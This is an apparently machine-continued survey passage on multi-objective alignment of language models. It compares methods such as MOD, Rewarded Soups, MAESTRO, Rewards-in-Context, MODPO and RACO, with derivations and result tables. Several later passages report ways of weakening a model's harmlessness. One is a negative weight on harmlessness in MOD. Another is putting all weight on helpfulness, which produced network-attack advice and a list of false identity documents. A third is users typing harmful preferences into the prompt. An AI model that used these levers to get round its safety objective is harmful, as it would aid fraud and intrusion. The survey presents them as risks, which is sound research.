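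Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that averaging the weights of specialist models is not guaranteed to work in general. In one of their examples, attention layers use the query and key matrices only through their product, so reversing the signs of both leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But averaging the original and reversed models equally sets both matrices to zero, so the average can be useless even when both models are good. Specialists that start from the same model are unlikely to differ this drastically.

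### Mixing the specialists' probabilities

Shi and colleagues combine the specialists' output probabilities instead of their parameters, in a method called Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD). The justification comes from the exact solution of the penalized objective. If specialist k has reached its optimum, then

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_k(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_k(x,y)/\beta}$$

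where Z_k makes the probabilities sum to one. Raising each specialist's probability to the power w_k and multiplying the results gives

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\sum_k w_k}\; e^{\,\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)/\beta}}{\prod_k Z_k(x)^{w_k}}$$

The weights sum to one, so the exponent of π_ref is 1, and the sum in the other exponent is the scalarized reward r_w divided by β. The denominator is the same for every response, so rescaling the product gives exactly the model that MORLHF would reach for this preference vector if its training were perfect. The product is a weighted geometric mean.

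The same three responses, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), confirm this. The starting model and β are as before.

| Model | First response | Second response | Balanced response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for objective 1 | 94.7% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Specialist for objective 2 | 0.6% | 94.7% | 4.7% |
| Ordinary average of the two | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.7% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 38.4% | 38.4% | 23.3% |
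| Exact optimum for equal weights | 38.4% | 38.4% | 23.3% |

The geometric mean favors responses that both specialists find acceptable, which an ordinary average does not.

The derivation applies to complete responses, but there are far too many of these to rescale over, so MOD multiplies the specialists' probabilities for the next token and picks the token with the highest product. This ignores how well the specialists will agree later in the response. Suppose both specialists give the opening words A and B equal probability. After B, they agree on how to continue. After A, one gives two possible continuations 90% and 10%, while the other gives them 10% and 90%. The token-by-token product still gives A and B 50% each, but the exact mixture gives A only 37.5%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality.

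The derivation also assumes that all the specialists share a starting model and β, and that each has reached its optimum. A specialist trained with half the β has twice the exponent, so it counts as if its weight were doubled. One that stopped training early has less influence than a fully trained specialist with the same weight. A developer who combines specialists from different projects will therefore probably need to adjust the weights by testing.

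On a dialogue task with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, MOD earned a 12.8% higher overall reward than Rewarded Soups at equal weights. It also beat Rewarded Soups on each pair of objectives but trailed MORLHF on harmlessness and humor. In Kong and colleagues' later comparison on three tasks, however, MOD and Rewarded Soups had almost identical average scores. MOD runs all K specialists for every token and keeps a KV cache for each. With scores this close, the extra compute and memory are hard to justify when the specialists can be averaged.

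MOD is more useful when averaging is impossible, because it requires only that the specialists share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter programming model with two general models of 13 billion parameters. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on programming and 44 on grade-school math, compared with 41.7 and 33 for the programming model alone. With equal weights, the programming score fell to 22.0, below that of any of the three models.

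### Training the specialists on mixtures

A model trained on one reward may become very bad at the others, which makes it poorly suited to merging into a compromise. *Bone Soups* (2025) therefore trains K models on different mixtures of the rewards and merges those. With two objectives, one model might use weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other 0.3 and 0.7.

The merging coefficients then have to differ from the preference vector. To serve weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the program finds a coefficient c that satisfies 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.6. This gives c = 0.75, so the merged model is 75% the first model and 25% the second. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the coefficients are 1.5 and −0.5, so the merged model lies beyond the first model, in the direction away from the second.

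On a Reddit summarization task, *Bone Soups* reports a clearly better front than Rewarded Soups or MOD. Lee and colleagues also found it to be the strongest of the merging methods they tested, but very sensitive to the mixture used in training. The front collapsed with some mixtures, including the 0.6 that the original paper recommends. Large coefficients may be one reason. With training weights of 0.6 and 0.4, putting all the weight on one objective requires coefficients of 3 and −2, compared with 1.75 and −0.75 for training weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The closer the two models are, the further the method has to extrapolate. Trying another mixture means training all K models again, so tuning can use more compute than the method saves.

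### A different mixture for every prompt

All the merging methods so far use the same coefficients for every prompt. Kong and colleagues argue that the best coefficients depend on the prompt. For example, the harmlessness specialist matters much more for a dangerous prompt than for an innocent one.

They tested this by trying many merging coefficients on each prompt and keeping the one with the highest weighted reward. On BeaverTails with equal weights, this gave an average score of 0.65, compared with 0.58 when using the preference vector. The largest gains were 13% on BeaverTails, 19% on an assistant task and 25% on summarization.

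These figures overstate the benefit of adapting to the prompt. Choosing the best of many responses raises the score even if the coefficients don't matter, because some responses score higher by luck. This effect appears substantial. When all the weight is on one objective, the specialist for that objective should already be close to the best choice, yet the test still found a gain of 19% on one summarization reward.

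Evolutionary Soups starts with K specialists, each an adapter on the same frozen base model. It then adds a gate, a small network with about a million parameters. At each layer of the model, the gate takes the intermediate result for the current token and computes mixing coefficients, which set how much of each adapter's output to add. The coefficients can therefore differ between prompts, tokens and layers.

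An evolutionary search finds good gates. It begins with 20 random gates for two objectives, or 40 for three, and repeats these steps:

1. Create new gates by combining the parameters of existing ones and adding random noise.
2. Test all the gates on a fresh sample of prompts.
3. Discard every gate that another one dominates.
4. From the rest, keep the gates that together have the largest hypervolume.

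When a user states a preference, the program looks up which of the surviving gates had the best score for it. The gates never receive the preference vector. Kong and colleagues compared the methods at 11 preference vectors for two objectives and 21 for three. The table shows the average weighted score.

| Task | MORLHF | Rewarded Soups | MOD | Evolutionary Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, two objectives | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
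| Summarization, three objectives | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Assistant, three objectives | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Evolutionary Soups beat the other merging methods on every task, but part of its advantage may come from how a model was chosen for each preference. With Evolutionary Soups, the choice could be made from a set of tested gates, while Rewarded Soups was limited to using the preference vector as its coefficients. Rame and colleagues recommend trying several coefficients on validation prompts, and doing so would probably narrow the gap.

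Setting coefficients separately for each layer doesn't always help much. With Llama 2 7B on BeaverTails, replacing the layer-by-layer coefficients with one set per prompt lowered the average score from 0.776 to 0.750. With Qwen2 7B, the same change lowered it only from 0.806 to 0.804.

Kong and colleagues list inference as taking K times as much computation as a single model. But by their formula, the base model's large matrices are needed only once per token, and each adapter adds just over 1% to the arithmetic. The search requires more computation, taking more than twice as many GPU-hours as training the specialists. It also can't produce abilities that the specialists lack, which Kong and colleagues suggest is why MORLHF remained ahead on the assistant task.

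### Building the preference into the parameters

Merging methods never train the intermediate trade-offs that they offer. A preference-conditioned model does, because its training includes many different preference vectors.

*Panacea* (2024) makes the preference vector part of a LoRA adapter. Each matrix in the model's attention and feed-forward layers becomes

$$W(w) = W_0 + \sum_{i}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top} + s\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_k q_k^{\top}$$

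W₀ is the frozen original. The vectors u, v, p and q and the numbers σ and s are learned. Both σ and s start at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. The first sum is the same for every user, and the second contains one small matrix for each objective, multiplied by that objective's weight. In every training iteration, the program draws a random preference vector, inserts it into the formula and trains the model on the combined objective for that vector.

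The second sum resembles a small version of Rewarded Soups, since it adds one component per objective, each scaled by that objective's weight. But Panacea trains the components together, at the mixtures users will later request. After training, the program can compute W(w) once for a given user and then run an ordinary model.

Conditional Language Policy, also from 2024, similarly keeps several copies of some parameters and combines them in proportions that depend on the preference vector. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to control how much risk a model takes, and places these parameters in the attention layers. Lee and colleagues cite a warning from the Conditional Language Policy work that models which read the preference from the prompt are especially sensitive to how often each preference appears in training.

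### Choosing which preferences to train on

MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, writes the preference into the prompt and adjusts during training which preferences appear most often. The earlier example of a model that answers a question about hunting in three ways used this method.

Preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become the sentence "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A short description of each objective follows, and then the user's question. The model needs no new parameters to receive the preference, and a user can change the weights with every request.

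The program samples preference vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that sum to one, which has one setting, α_k, for each objective. With two objectives and both settings at 1, all vectors are equally likely. With both at 5, the first weight falls between 0.3 and 0.7 in 80% of draws. With both at 0.5, one weight is above 0.9 in 41% of draws, twice as often as when both settings are 1.

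Each iteration of training has three parts.

**Finding badly served preferences.** The program starts with both settings at 1. In each iteration it draws eight prompts with eight preference vectors, and the current model responds. For each objective, a response gets a score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of the other seven responses that it beats. The weighted sum of these scores is R. The program then updates every setting:

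$$\alpha_k \leftarrow \alpha_k\, e^{-\eta g_k}, \qquad g_k = \text{average of } (R - \bar{R})\,\big(\log w_k - \mathbb{E}[\log w_k]\big)$$

R̄ is the average score in the batch, η is 0.1 for two objectives, and the expectation is the average value of log w_k under the current distribution, which is −1 for two objectives and a uniform distribution. Suppose a response to weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2 below average. It contributes −0.18 to g₁ and 0.26 to g₂, which raises α₁ and lowers α₂, so similar preferences become more common. If the weights had been equal, the same low score would have raised both α₁ and α₂ and concentrated the distribution around equal weights.

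The program generates rollouts by drawing 64 prompts, pairing each with a preference vector from the updated distribution, and having the model respond. The eight test responses in the first part increase the number of rollouts by one eighth.

**Updating the model.** MAESTRO uses PPO with one value head per objective. A value head is a small output layer on the language model that predicts one reward, so K heads take far less memory than K value models. For each token, MAESTRO computes an advantage for each objective, combines them using the weights in the response's prompt, and makes the usual clipped update.

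Lee and colleagues describe the method as a game in which an adversary picks the distribution with the lowest average return and the model is trained to raise that return. An average over all preferences can hide losses for some users. If a change gains one point on 90% of preferences and loses one on the remaining 10%, the average still rises by 0.8.

The weakness of this approach is that a low return doesn't always mean poor training. When objectives conflict, even the best possible model has a lower weighted reward at balanced preferences than at extreme ones, as in the invented table of five models. The adversary may therefore keep directing training toward balanced preferences after the model can no longer improve on them. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable return would avoid this, but finding that return requires the MORLHF runs. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that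 the update is a heuristic, not an exact solution of the game.

### How well the conditioned model works

In their main ablation, a test that removes or replaces one part of a method, Lee and colleagues compared the adversary with three fixed distributions. They trained models on Anthropic's dialogue data for two pairs of objectives.

| Sampling of preferences | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humor and helpfulness |
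|---|---|---|
| Mostly balanced (both settings at 5) | Best of the fixed distributions | Worst, with a collapsed front |
| Mostly extreme (both at 0.5) | Worse than mostly balanced | Recovers much of the front |
| Adversary | Same range, better trade-offs | Widest front |

A developer who tuned the distribution on one pair of objectives would thus have chosen badly for the other. Perhaps the adversary's main practical benefit is that it removes the need to search over distributions, which would take another full run for each setting.

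Other parts of the method mattered less. Replacing the rank-based score with a simple rescaling of each reward hardly changed the results, though rescaling requires knowing each reward's range in advance. Removing the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt narrowed the front at the extremes.

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO matched or exceeded MORLHF's front using less than a tenth of the GPU-hours. Lee and colleagues also measured each method's weighted reward for the preference it served worst among the 11. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

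| Objectives | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soups | Panacea | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails: harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| BeaverTails: humor, helpfulness | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| Summaries: quality, faithfulness | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.62 | −0.28 |

The adversary clearly helped on BeaverTails, where the objectives conflict, but not on summaries, where the two rewards are nearly unrelated. With another pair of summary rewards, MAESTRO gave nearly the same response at every preference. MORLHF's separate models also differed only slightly on that pair, so there was little trade-off to learn. The figures for Panacea come from Lee and colleagues' reimplementation, because no code was available that would run in their setup.

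They also tested whether a model could handle objectives it had not been trained on. A model trained for harmlessness and helpfulness was prompted for humor and helpfulness, and the reverse. It covered most of the front that direct training reached, and its range was four to five times that of the SFT model with the same prompts.

This result is encouraging but shows only limited generalization, because both pairs include helpfulness and only one objective was new. The humor reward also favors short, casual replies over long explanations. A model that has learned to write shorter replies when helpfulness has less weight could therefore score higher on humor without having learned to follow the request for it. A test with two new objectives would be more convincing.

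The KL penalty may need adjusting in a conditioned model. If the model ignored the preference vector, each of the K rewards would have an average weight of 1/K, while the penalty would keep its full strength. Lee and colleagues divided the penalty coefficient β by K, and the Pareto fronts improved. Those runs also let the model move further from its starting point in another way, so the effect of β alone is unclear.

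### Adjusting the system after deployment

The methods differ in how easily developers can change them later. Adding an objective takes one more specialist with Rewarded Soups or MOD, and a new grid of runs with MORLHF. A conditioned model needs retraining unless the kind of transfer that Lee and colleagues found suffices. If a reward model is faulty, developers using specialists can replace only the affected one, but in a conditioned model the fault may have influenced every trade-off.

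Developers also have to decide which preferences to allow. Kong and colleagues' system refused to explain how to hack a computer network when the weights were equal, but gave general advice on attacking one when all the weight was on helpfulness. MOD also accepts negative weights, because its derivation only requires that the weights sum to one. Shi and colleagues used a weight of −1 on harmlessness to make a model more harmful than the helpfulness specialist. A deployed system should therefore limit the range of weights. This limit is harder to enforce with MAESTRO, because users could type a preference into their message and the model may follow it. Panacea receives the preference separately from the prompt, so the developer controls it.

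The table below assumes a base model with 7 billion parameters and adapters of the size Kong and colleagues used.

| Situation | Method | Training runs | Memory for weights | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P is no larger than K, and the preferences are fixed | MORLHF | P | 14 GB + 0.19 GB per preference | One model |
| P is large, and objectives or rewards may change later | Rewarded Soups | K, plus one for each new objective | 14 GB + 0.19 GB per objective | One model after merging |
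| The specialists differ in size or design | MOD | None if they already exist | All the specialists at once | K models |
| Balanced trade-offs matter most, and there is time to tune | Bone Soups | K for each mixture tried | 14 GB + 0.19 GB per objective | One model after merging |
| Heavy use will repay a long search | Evolutionary Soups | K, plus the search | 14 GB + 0.19 GB per objective | One model plus K adapters |
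| P is large, K is two or three, and preferences change with each request | MAESTRO | 1 | 14 GB + 0.19 GB | One model |
| P is large, and users must not set the preference in the prompt | Panacea | 1 | 14 GB + one adapter | One model |

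## Supervised and preference-pair alternatives for language models

MAESTRO and Panacea each cover every preference with a single reinforcement-learning run. Other methods skip reinforcement learning and train on scored responses, pairs of responses or another model's probabilities. Several of them still generate outputs during training, and most still need reward models.

### Writing the scores into the prompt

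Rewards-in-Context, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a form of reward-conditioned fine-tuning. Each training example states the scores that its response earned, so the model learns what a response with those scores looks like, and a user can later request particular scores. The offline stage has four steps:

1. The K reward models score every response in an existing dataset.
2. The program normalizes each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If helpfulness scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.4, a raw score of 3.1 becomes 1.5.
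3. The program adds the normalized scores to the end of the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, each after a marker for its reward.
4. The model trains on the extended prompts with the ordinary SFT loss.

Bad responses stay in the dataset as examples of low scores, whereas ordinary SFT would teach the model to imitate them. Adding an objective requires one more reward model and a few more tokens in each prompt, but no additional training run.

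SteerLM (2023) had already fine-tuned models on responses labeled with several attributes. Yang and colleagues point out that SteerLM uses a small set of values for each attribute, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10, which may make it harder for the model to extrapolate to higher scores. It also isn't designed to reach the Pareto front. When it generates new responses for further training, it reuses the scores that came with the original prompts.

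Rewards-in-Context goes further by generating new training data, because existing data contains few responses that do well on several objectives. In its online stage, the program draws 20,000 prompts and requests the maximum score on every reward except one, for which it picks a random score. The model answers the prompts, and the reward models score its answers. The program then replaces the requested scores with the actual ones, so even an answer that scores lower than requested becomes a correctly labelled training example.

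Next, the program keeps only the answers that score above the 0.7 quantile, in the top 30%, on at least one reward. This would keep 51% of the answers if two rewards were unrelated and 60% if they were perfectly opposed. The filter favors extremes. If the scores on each reward follow a standard normal distribution, the 0.7 quantile is 0.52, so the program drops an answer that scores 0.5 on both rewards but keeps one that scores 0.6 and −3. The model then trains for another 4,000 steps on the remaining answers and some of the original data, filtered in the same way.

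The method needs no value model or KL penalty, but it uses the reward models in both stages and generates 20,000 answers in each online round. Yang and colleagues ran two online rounds for two of their four reward pairs and none for the other two.

### From a preference to requested scores

Users give a preference vector, but the model takes scores as input, so the program has to convert the preferences into scores. The simplest rule is linear, with a weight of 0 giving the minimum score and a weight of 1 the maximum. If scores range from −4 to 4, equal weights give a target of 0 on both objectives, which corresponds to an average response even though the training data contains better ones.

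Yang and colleagues derive other rules from a small optimization problem. Let z_i be the score on objective i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They assume that the model delivers whatever scores the program requests, within a limit:

$$\max_{z}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le 1$$

The number p sets the assumed shape of the Pareto front. For two objectives, p = 2 gives a quarter circle, and the solution is

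$$z_i = \frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

As p grows, the quarter circle bulges toward a square. At p = ∞ the objectives no longer conflict, and the solution is to request the maximum on everything, whatever the user prefers. To make the requests depend on the preference again, Yang and colleagues lower them for objectives with a below-average weight:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/K \\[2pt] r_i^{\min} + K w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i < 1/K \end{cases}$$

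Here R_i is the requested score, and r_i^min and r_i^max are the ends of the range. This rule is more a practical adjustment than a result of the theory, but the main experiments use it.

Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and both scores range from −4 to 4. Under the p = ∞ rule, the requested score for the first objective is 4, because its weight is above one half. The requested score for the second is −4 + 2 × 0.2 × 8 = −0.8. Under the p = 2 rule, the z values are 0.970 and 0.243, so the requested scores are 3.76 and −2.06.

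| Weights | Linear rule | p = 2 rule | p = ∞ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0.0 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 2.4 and −2.4 | 3.76 and −2.06 | 4 and −0.8 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.66 and 1.66 | 4 and 4 |

The range comes from drawing 50,000 random numbers from a normal distribution and taking the largest and smallest, which are usually close to 4 and −4. Using the dataset's own extremes would let a few outliers determine the requests.

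In the table's first row, the user gives harmlessness no weight, which means indifference to it, but under all three rules the program requests the lowest harmlessness score in the range. Yang and colleagues show a conversation in which someone wants a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed the false documents to obtain. With equal weights, it described an ordinary job application, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it didn't understand the question. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful scores directly, which is also a risk with MAESTRO.

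### How Rewards-in-Context compares with reinforcement learning

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B. For dialogue, Yang and colleagues paired helpfulness with harmlessness and with humor. For summaries of Reddit posts, they paired faithfulness to the source with each of two measures of summary quality. On 2,000 test prompts, Rewards-in-Context had a better Pareto front than MORLHF and Rewarded Soups for all four pairs, and it used about a tenth of MORLHF's GPU-hours.

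The advantage was clearest on summaries, probably because the methods had different starting points. The base model wrote faithful summaries that scored poorly on quality, and SFT raised their quality but made them less faithful. MORLHF and Rewarded Soups started from the SFT model and had trouble recovering the lost faithfulness, whereas Rewards-in-Context started from the base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. MORLHF also used a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, which Rewards-in-Context did not. The test compared only rewards, so it didn't account for any benefit of staying close.

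Rewards-in-Context produced the most balanced scores of the methods tested when three dialogue objectives had equal weights. Across other preferences, it had a better front than Rewarded Soups. It also worked on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, although larger models generally did better.

Removing parts of the method showed that offline training alone gives a good front, and the online stage improves it. Most of that improvement came from training on the new answers. Filtering them added only a little, and mixing in original data made no clear difference. The p = 2 and p = ∞ rules gave very similar results, and both beat the linear rule.

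Rewards-in-Context failed when the rewards were positively correlated. Yang and colleagues tried two reward models trained on very similar data (correlation 0.60), and then the length and reading difficulty of summaries (correlation 0.35). Changing the preference didn't produce a clear Pareto front in either case. They suspect that the model learned to follow one score and ignore the other. This failure may matter little in practice, but it shows that the model doesn't necessarily use every number in its prompt.

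### Requesting scores that the data never contained

The main objection to reward conditioning is that a user can request a combination of scores that no training example had. A short calculation shows why this matters. If D(y | x) is the distribution of responses in the training data and R is the requested set of scores, a perfectly trained model produces

$$\pi(y \mid x, R) = \frac{D(y \mid x)\;P(R \mid x, y)}{P(R \mid x)}$$

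The term P(R | x, y) is 1 if response y has exactly the scores R and 0 otherwise. The model therefore reproduces the part of the data that earned those scores. The denominator is the share of responses to this prompt that earned them. If no response did, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the training data doesn't determine what the model will do.

The same formula explains a problem with this kind of training in games and robotics, where luck affects the outcome. A model trained on the records of gamblers and asked for a large profit would learn to buy lottery tickets, because the people who made large profits had bought them. Language models avoid this problem as long as the reward model always gives the same response the same score, but missing data is still a problem for them.

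The p = ∞ rule routinely produces such requests. With equal weights, it sets the requested score to 4 on both objectives. If the scores were normally distributed, about five responses in a dataset of 160,000 would reach 4 on any one reward. If the two rewards were also independent, only about one response in a billion would reach 4 on both, and conflict between the rewards makes such responses even rarer. The requested scores are also the same for every prompt, even though some dangerous questions have no answer that is both very helpful and very harmless. Yang and colleagues mention adapting requests to the context as future work.

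In practice the model handles these requests sensibly, because it generalizes from other prompts and scores. Yang and colleagues found that, with a single reward, the scores a model earned rose with the scores they requested. But the rise probably levels off, because the p = 2 and p = ∞ rules gave nearly the same fronts even though, at equal weights, the first sets the requested score on both objectives to 1.66 and the second sets it to 4.

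The online stage partly fills the gap. If the program requests scores of 4 and 4 and the answer gets 1.2 and 0.9, the next round of training has a new example at 1.2 and 0.9, a combination that may have been rare before. Repeating this extends the range of scores in the data, but only to scores that the model's own answers achieve. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, though it generates new answers at every step instead of in one or two large batches.

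*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this difference matters. Gupta and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 XS with Rewards-in-Context, using two online rounds, and compared it with a method that generates new answers throughout training. On summaries, Rewards-in-Context soon offered a wide range of trade-offs, but further training did not improve them. The other method started with higher rewards but a narrower range, which kept widening. The researchers suspect that SFT causes the plateau. More online rounds might postpone it, but each requires some of the generation that Rewards-in-Context was meant to avoid.

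### Training on a hundred good examples

A developer can train a model only on examples that suit a given preference, instead of teaching it what every score looks like. Gu, Wang and colleagues do this in *ParetoHqD*, training a separate model for each preference on very little data.

The program scores the dataset and finds the examples that no other example dominates. It collects these, finds the non-dominated examples among the rest, and repeats until it has enough. For 11 preferences, it collects at least 550 examples.

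To match examples to a preference, the program draws a line in reward space from the ideal point, where every reward is at its maximum, through the point that the linear rule would give. If both rewards ran from −4 to 4, the line for weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would go from (4, 4) through (2.4, −2.4). Along this line, the second reward falls by four points for each point the first falls. The model for this preference trains on the 100 examples closest to the line.

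Training takes 200 steps of 8 examples each, or 16 passes over the same 100 examples, which risks overfitting. A second stage adds new data to reduce this risk. With two objectives, the models for the two extreme preferences and the balanced one each generate answers to 10,000 prompts. Every model then trains on 50 of the best new answers, again those closest to its line.

For harmlessness and helpfulness, Gu and colleagues measured hypervolume and counted collapsed responses, meaning those that repeat a short phrase more than three times or have fewer than five words.

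| Method | Collapsed responses | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 35% | 0.38 |
| Rewarded Soups | 31% | 0.36 |
| MOD | 50% | 0.35 |
| MODPO | 14% | 0.51 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 42% | 0.63 |
| ParetoHqD | 7% | 0.75 |

Rewards-in-Context had the second-best hypervolume but the second-worst rate of collapse, so average reward scores can evidently look good even when many responses are useless. The hypervolumes of MORLHF and MODPO are somewhat too low for a fair comparison, because Gu and colleagues ran these two methods at only 5 preferences and the others at 11.

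They attribute the collapse to weighted sums, which give the same value to examples with very different trade-offs, but in their ablation most of the improvement came from using a small set of good examples. With SFT on the full-size dataset, ranked by weighted sum, 36% of responses collapsed. With only 100 examples, 6.7% collapsed when the examples were chosen by weighted sum and 6.1% when they were chosen by distance to the line.

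The line did help to produce different models for different preferences. Weighted sums selected many of the same examples for neighboring preferences. On a dataset that Gu and colleagues constructed with an inward-curving front, weighted sums selected no examples from the curved part. This objection to weighted sums failed for reinforcement learning because a language model can mix two kinds of response, but it is valid here because the program can only pick the highest-scoring examples from a fixed list.

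The program compares responses to different prompts, which is a weakness because an answer to an innocent question can easily score well on both rewards. The selected examples may therefore reflect easy prompts more than good trade-offs. The method also saves less generation than its small training sets suggest. Generating and scoring the new answers took 84% of its 56 GPU-hours, though the total was less than half of what Gu and colleagues measured for Rewards-in-Context. Each additional preference adds less than 1 GPU-hour of training in the first stage.

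### Adding other objectives to preference pairs

DPO learns from pairs of responses without generating any during training, so it is an obvious basis for a method that needs less compute. But a pair usually records a preference on only one objective. The simplest solution, DPO loss weighting, computes a separate DPO loss for each objective's pairs and minimizes the weighted sum.

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derive from the exact solution of the penalized objective, trains on pairs for one objective k and uses reward models for the rest. In the exact solution, the weighted sum of the rewards equals β times the log-ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's, up to a constant. Solving for r_k and substituting it into the formula for a person's choice gives the loss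 for one pair:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\,\beta\,\Delta \;-\; \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\big(r_j(x,y_w) - r_j(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right)$$

Here Δ is the log-ratio for the preferred response minus the log-ratio for the rejected one. With a single objective, the sum disappears and this is the ordinary DPO loss.

The sum acts as a margin. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and people preferred the first response for its helpfulness, but it scores 2 points lower than the second on harmlessness. At the start of training Δ is 0, so the loss gives this preference a probability of σ(2), or 88%, and the pair changes the model little. If the preferred response instead scored 2 points higher on harmlessness, the probability would be 12%, and the pair would push the model strongly toward that response.

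Training can reverse a human choice. If 70% of people find the first response more helpful, its lead in helpfulness is 0.85 points. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.58, so the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is lower in the trained model than in the reference model. MORLHF with perfect training would reach the same result.

MODPO needs reward models for all the objectives except k, but these models need to score the pairs only once. Each preference vector then takes one training run, which uses about as much compute as DPO. The number of runs still grows with P.

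In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails and labelled the pairs with two existing reward models, so that the same models could judge the results fairly. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's and took a third of the GPU time per model. MODPO did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because models trained with reinforcement learning quickly learn to refuse. MODPO also beat DPO loss weighting and the averaging of separate DPO models. Zhou and colleagues, unlike Yang and colleagues, measured how far each model had moved from its starting point. The distances were similar with β at 0.1. With β at 0.5, MODPO had a larger advantage, but its models had also moved slightly further.

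On long answers to factual questions, MODPO again did better than MORLHF, especially when one reward measured relevance or factual accuracy. Those rewards take only a few distinct values, which may have made MORLHF's updates noisier. Yang and colleagues later found that MODPO handled dialogue well but failed to align the two objectives on Reddit summaries. Like any method that uses fixed pairs, MODPO depends on whether the pairs contain the trade-offs that users will want.

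### Making new pairs during training

Multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), the method that Gupta and colleagues compared with Rewards-in-Context, creates its pairs as it trains. For each prompt, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws a random preference vector and writes it into the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. The current model writes two responses.
3. The reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one.
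4. The model makes an ordinary DPO update on this pair.

This produces one preference-conditioned model for all preferences. Its input is a weight for each objective rather than a target score, so a user can't request an impossible combination of scores. However, the method keeps only the order of the two responses, so a pair with weighted sums of 0.51 and 0.50 has the same effect as one with 0.9 and 0.1.

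MO-ODPO uses a supervised loss, but it also generates responses throughout training, scores them and runs a reference model. It takes 10 operations per parameter per token by the earlier count, the same as GRPO with a KL penalty. Its savings over MORLHF come from training one model instead of P.

Gupta and colleagues gave all the methods roughly equal compute. On dialogue and summaries, with two sizes of PaLM 2, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and a preference-conditioned model trained with reinforcement learning. Only averaging two online-DPO specialists reached higher rewards at the extremes, but it produced worse compromises between those extremes. In comparisons scored by Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger language model, MO-ODPO's win rates were also 3 to 15 percentage points above those of the other methods.

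The choice of preference weights during training mattered here, as it did for MAESTRO. On dialogue, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights produced nearly the same responses at every preference.

### Pairs without reward models

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* introduced RACO in February 2026. RACO needs neither reward models nor generated responses. Each objective has its own preference labels and DPO loss, as in DPO loss weighting, but RACO corrects each update when the objectives conflict.

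The program computes a gradient g_i for each loss and their weighted sum g₀. It then looks for the mixture of gradients that does most for the objective g₀ serves worst, and adds a step in that direction:

$$g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert}$$

G is the mixture, and c, a number between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. With the earlier gradients of (1, 0) and (−3, 3) and equal weights, the plain average changes the objectives by −1 and 7.5. With c at 0.4, the changes are −0.28 and 5.3. With c at 0.7, they are 0.26 and 3.7, so both objectives improve.

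A large correction can favor an objective that the user cares little about. RACO therefore caps each objective's coefficient in the mixture at the user's weight for it. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction would give the gradients coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7, the cap lowers the 0.7 to 0.2. Rescaling the coefficients to sum to 1 then gives 0.6 and 0.4.

The paper proves that training approaches a stationary point of the weighted loss where no small change improves every objective. Any stationary point of a weighted loss has this property when the weights are positive, and plain loss weighting aims for the same kind of point, so the guarantee is weaker than it may seem. A second proof shows that, with two objectives, the cap guarantees at least as much progress on the weighted loss at each step. The case for RACO therefore depends mostly on its experiments.

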